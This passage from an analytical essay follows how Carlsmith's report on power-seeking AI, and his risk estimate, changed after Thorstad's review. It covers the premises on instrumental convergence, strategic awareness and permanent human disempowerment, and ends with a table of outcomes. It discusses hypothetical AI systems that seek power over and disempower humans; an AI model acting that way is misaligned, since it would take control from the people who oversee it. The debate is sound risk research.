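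A 1% estimate is also much better supported for Carlsmith's scenario than for the carols. He argued for his estimate at length, and ten of the twelve reviewers who read the argument gave totals of 0.4% or more. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but the superforecasters also estimated 1%. Thorstad can still say that all these people gave too much weight to poor arguments.

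Thorstad's point about rival claims gives him less support on Alignment Difficulty. Countless futures are as detailed as the one with the carols, so most of them must be very improbable. But Alignment Difficulty is the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones people would want to deploy, and its only rival is that they aren't. The number of rivals therefore gives no reason to start near 0.1%, and Thorstad needs evidence about AI systems to justify going that low.

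## What changed in the report and in its author's estimate

Open Philanthropy collected the reviews to help Carlsmith improve the next version of his report. He later published new versions and raised his overall estimate, which moved it further from Thorstad's.

### From 5% to over 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the Google Doc of his draft: "my estimate here has gone up; it's currently at >10%". The paper version he posted online that June has much the same note in its abstract, and both versions still give the original 5% beside it. He doesn't explain in either note why he raised the figure or which of his six credences had changed.

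Expecting advanced AI sooner can't fully explain the increase in his estimate. If he had become certain of Timelines and kept his other credences, his total would have been 7.9%. Certainty about Incentives as well would have raised it to 9.9%, and certainty about Catastrophe to 10.4%. So unless he had become almost sure of all three, a total above 10% requires a higher credence in Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment. Doubling Alignment Difficulty to 80% would be enough, as would putting Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment at 50% each and High-Impact Failures at 81%. He may have raised the total without revisiting the premises, but then his old credences were no longer consistent with it.

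Thorstad already assigned lower probabilities to all three of those premises than Carlsmith did, so the revision probably widened their disagreement. Carlsmith's new estimate is more than 450,000 times Thorstad's.

The change was not dramatic by Carlsmith's own standards. In the 2021 discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that his estimates ranged from 0.1% to 40% and that he held the numbers very lightly. The low end is below the range he got by varying the premises, but it is still about 5,000 times Thorstad's total. A commenter had complained that people who write about AI risk tend to publish low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith agreed that the cautious thing was to emphasise the higher estimates, and said he might revise the text to do so. But he wanted to keep that separate from his best guess, which he didn't want to push in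 either direction.

The reviews could have moved Carlsmith's estimate either way. Among the first ten he published, the median total was 2%, so moving towards the typical reviewer would have lowered his estimate. Moving towards the average would have raised it, since the average was about 16%, nearly all of which came from Kokotajlo and Soares. Thorstad's figure can't have raised Carlsmith's estimate, and if his arguments pushed it down at all, something else outweighed them.

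### Expecting to change one's mind

A year after the note, Carlsmith published *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. He argued that if we expect to feel more worried once we can see very advanced AI up close, we should be more worried now. This follows from the Bayesian rule that your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If you think seeing such machines would leave your estimate of the risk at either 18% or 4%, with equal probability, your estimate today should be 11%.

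The same rule limits the chance you can give to a large rise in your own estimate. Someone at 5% can expect at most an even chance of ever reaching 10%, so a rise like Carlsmith's is not strange. At Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, the chance of ever reaching 1% can be at most one in 50,000. If he thought there was even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next few decades would raise his estimate to 1%, it should already have been at least 0.001%, fifty times what he gave.

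This is a fair test of Thorstad's confidence, but it doesn't answer any of his objections. The rule is about keeping your beliefs consistent over time. It gives no reason to think AI systems will seek power, and Thorstad could accept it without changing his estimate if he doesn't expect to be persuaded.

Carlsmith has both raised and lowered his estimate. He cut it slightly in 2023, after the superforecasters' survey, and that is the closest it came to moving in Thorstad's direction.

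### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith kept editing the Google document, so it doesn't exactly preserve the April 2021 draft. One footnote's number had already changed by the time he answered an early comment. However, the form that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers quotes the definition of an APS system in full. In Garfinkel's copy, the descriptions of advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness match those in the June 2022 paper word for word. Thorstad had asked for more clarity about two of the three, so Carlsmith evidently didn't respond by rewriting the short definitions.

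Carlsmith could have clarified them later, where he discusses each property at more length. But in the 2022 paper he kept the same sections in the same order and added none on how much a system has to understand about power. In the Google document, the section on strategic awareness fits on one page, while the section on planning takes up about three.

Garfinkel had suggested a definition that would have partly met Thorstad's complaint about scope, because it specified what an APS system has to know. Under this definition, an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the underlying idea that developers may need to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to. He rejected the definition partly because it would include a system that only produces plans when asked and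 doesn't pursue any objective. He had also deliberately defined advanced capability relative to today's world, to allow for a future in which everyone's defences have improved and an APS system can't gain much power.

These are sensible reasons for rejecting Garfinkel's wording, but they don't answer Thorstad's question. "Reasonable accuracy" about the effects of gaining power could mean knowing that more computers would be useful, or knowing how to bring down a government. Lifland also wanted more clarity about strategic awareness, and Garfinkel had his own worries about planning. So even if Carlsmith improved his longer explanations, we couldn't assume he did so because of Thorstad.

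### The argument about power

The report's central hypothesis is that suitably strategic and intelligent agents will by default have "instrumental incentives" to gain and keep power. Its wording is the same in the Google document and the 2022 paper, so the gap Thorstad complained about, between having such an incentive and acting on it, was still there a year after the review.

Both texts introduce the hypothesis with a comparison between species. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, plausibly because we are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans developed, whereas we can control much of how we build AI. The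 comparison wouldn't satisfy Thorstad either, because it shows at most what AI systems could do to us if they tried.

Carlsmith replied to Thorstad on this point, but he made his fuller concession about instrumental convergence in the 2024 discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. There he said that criticism over the years, including Thorstad's blog posts and Garfinkel's review, had made it clearer to him how much an AI system's incentives matter. He also credited other work, such as Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

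This is the clearest sign that Thorstad influenced Carlsmith, but it came three years after the review, and Thorstad was one of several people Carlsmith credited. Carlsmith posted a revised version of the paper in August 2024, within weeks of the framework post, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism led to the revision.

### Permanent disempowerment

The Disempowerment premise also has the same wording in both texts. Garfinkel thought permanent disempowerment was the idea in the report that most needed clarifying. He asked whether it would cover a world run by computer emulations of human brains, as the economist Robin Hanson has imagined. Carlsmith said he was inclined to count such emulations as human. If they weren't human, and had gained power through fair trades that most people would have rejected on reflection, he thought it would be a borderline case of disempowerment.

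Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would happen and wasn't asking what the words meant, so the natural way for Carlsmith to accept his point was to lower the probability of Disempowerment. Carlsmith can't have lowered it by much in 2022. If he had cut it from 40% to 20% and left Timelines, Incentives and Catastrophe alone, his total would have been only 9.9% even with Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures at 100%, and the total he gave was higher than that.

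### The chapter that Thorstad co-edited

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version less than half as long as the original. It appeared in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, and Thorstad was one of the book's three editors. In the chapter's conclusion, Carlsmith returns to the comparison between species and says that we are learning to build something like a second advanced species without knowing whether we can control it.

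Editors often publish arguments they think are wrong, so Thorstad's role is little evidence of whether the chapter answered his objections. But in his own 2026 paper, he takes Carlsmith's argument from the chapter and again finds the case for instrumental convergence too weak, so in his view the third complaint still stands.

The chapter may also have made Thorstad more willing to critique the argument. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he preferred to respond to serious, peer-reviewed papers and was frustrated that people kept asking him to engage with forum posts and online chats. When he first wanted to write about extreme risks from AI, around 2021, he chose the argument about runaway growth in machine intelligence because it was the only one with enough academic work behind it for him to examine in depth.

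He also described a book he is writing, *Beyond Longtermism*. He distrusts objections meant to expose a single fatal flaw, because they have to rest on very strong claims. He would rather combine many overlapping objections that each rest on fairly modest claims. His 2021 estimate looks quite different, since it is low almost entirely because two of its credences are close to zero. Someone who followed the book's approach and halved each of Carlsmith's six credences would get about 0.08%, which is small but still some 3,600 times the figure in Thorstad's review.

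### Whether the complaints led to changes

Carlsmith doesn't mention Thorstad in his acknowledgements, but this means little, because he thanks people there for input on earlier stages of the project and includes only two of the ten named reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares. The published summary of the reviews lists each reviewer's objections without Carlsmith's replies, so it doesn't show whether he answered all four of Thorstad's objections. None of the four can be matched to a revision Carlsmith made because of the review.

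| Thorstad's complaint | What happened to the wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning is unclear | Short definition the same in the 2021 form and the 2022 paper | No revision of the definition; unsettled whether Carlsmith replied |
| The required scope of strategic awareness is unclear | Short definition the same in the 2021 form and the 2022 paper | No revision of the definition; unsettled whether Carlsmith replied |
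| Instrumental convergence needs more positive argument | Central hypothesis the same in the Google document and the 2022 paper | A reply that left the hypothesis unchanged; Carlsmith conceded the weakness in 2024 |
| Permanent disempowerment is unlikely | Premise the same in the Google document and the 2022 paper | Not accepted, since the estimate rose; unsettled whether Carlsmith replied |
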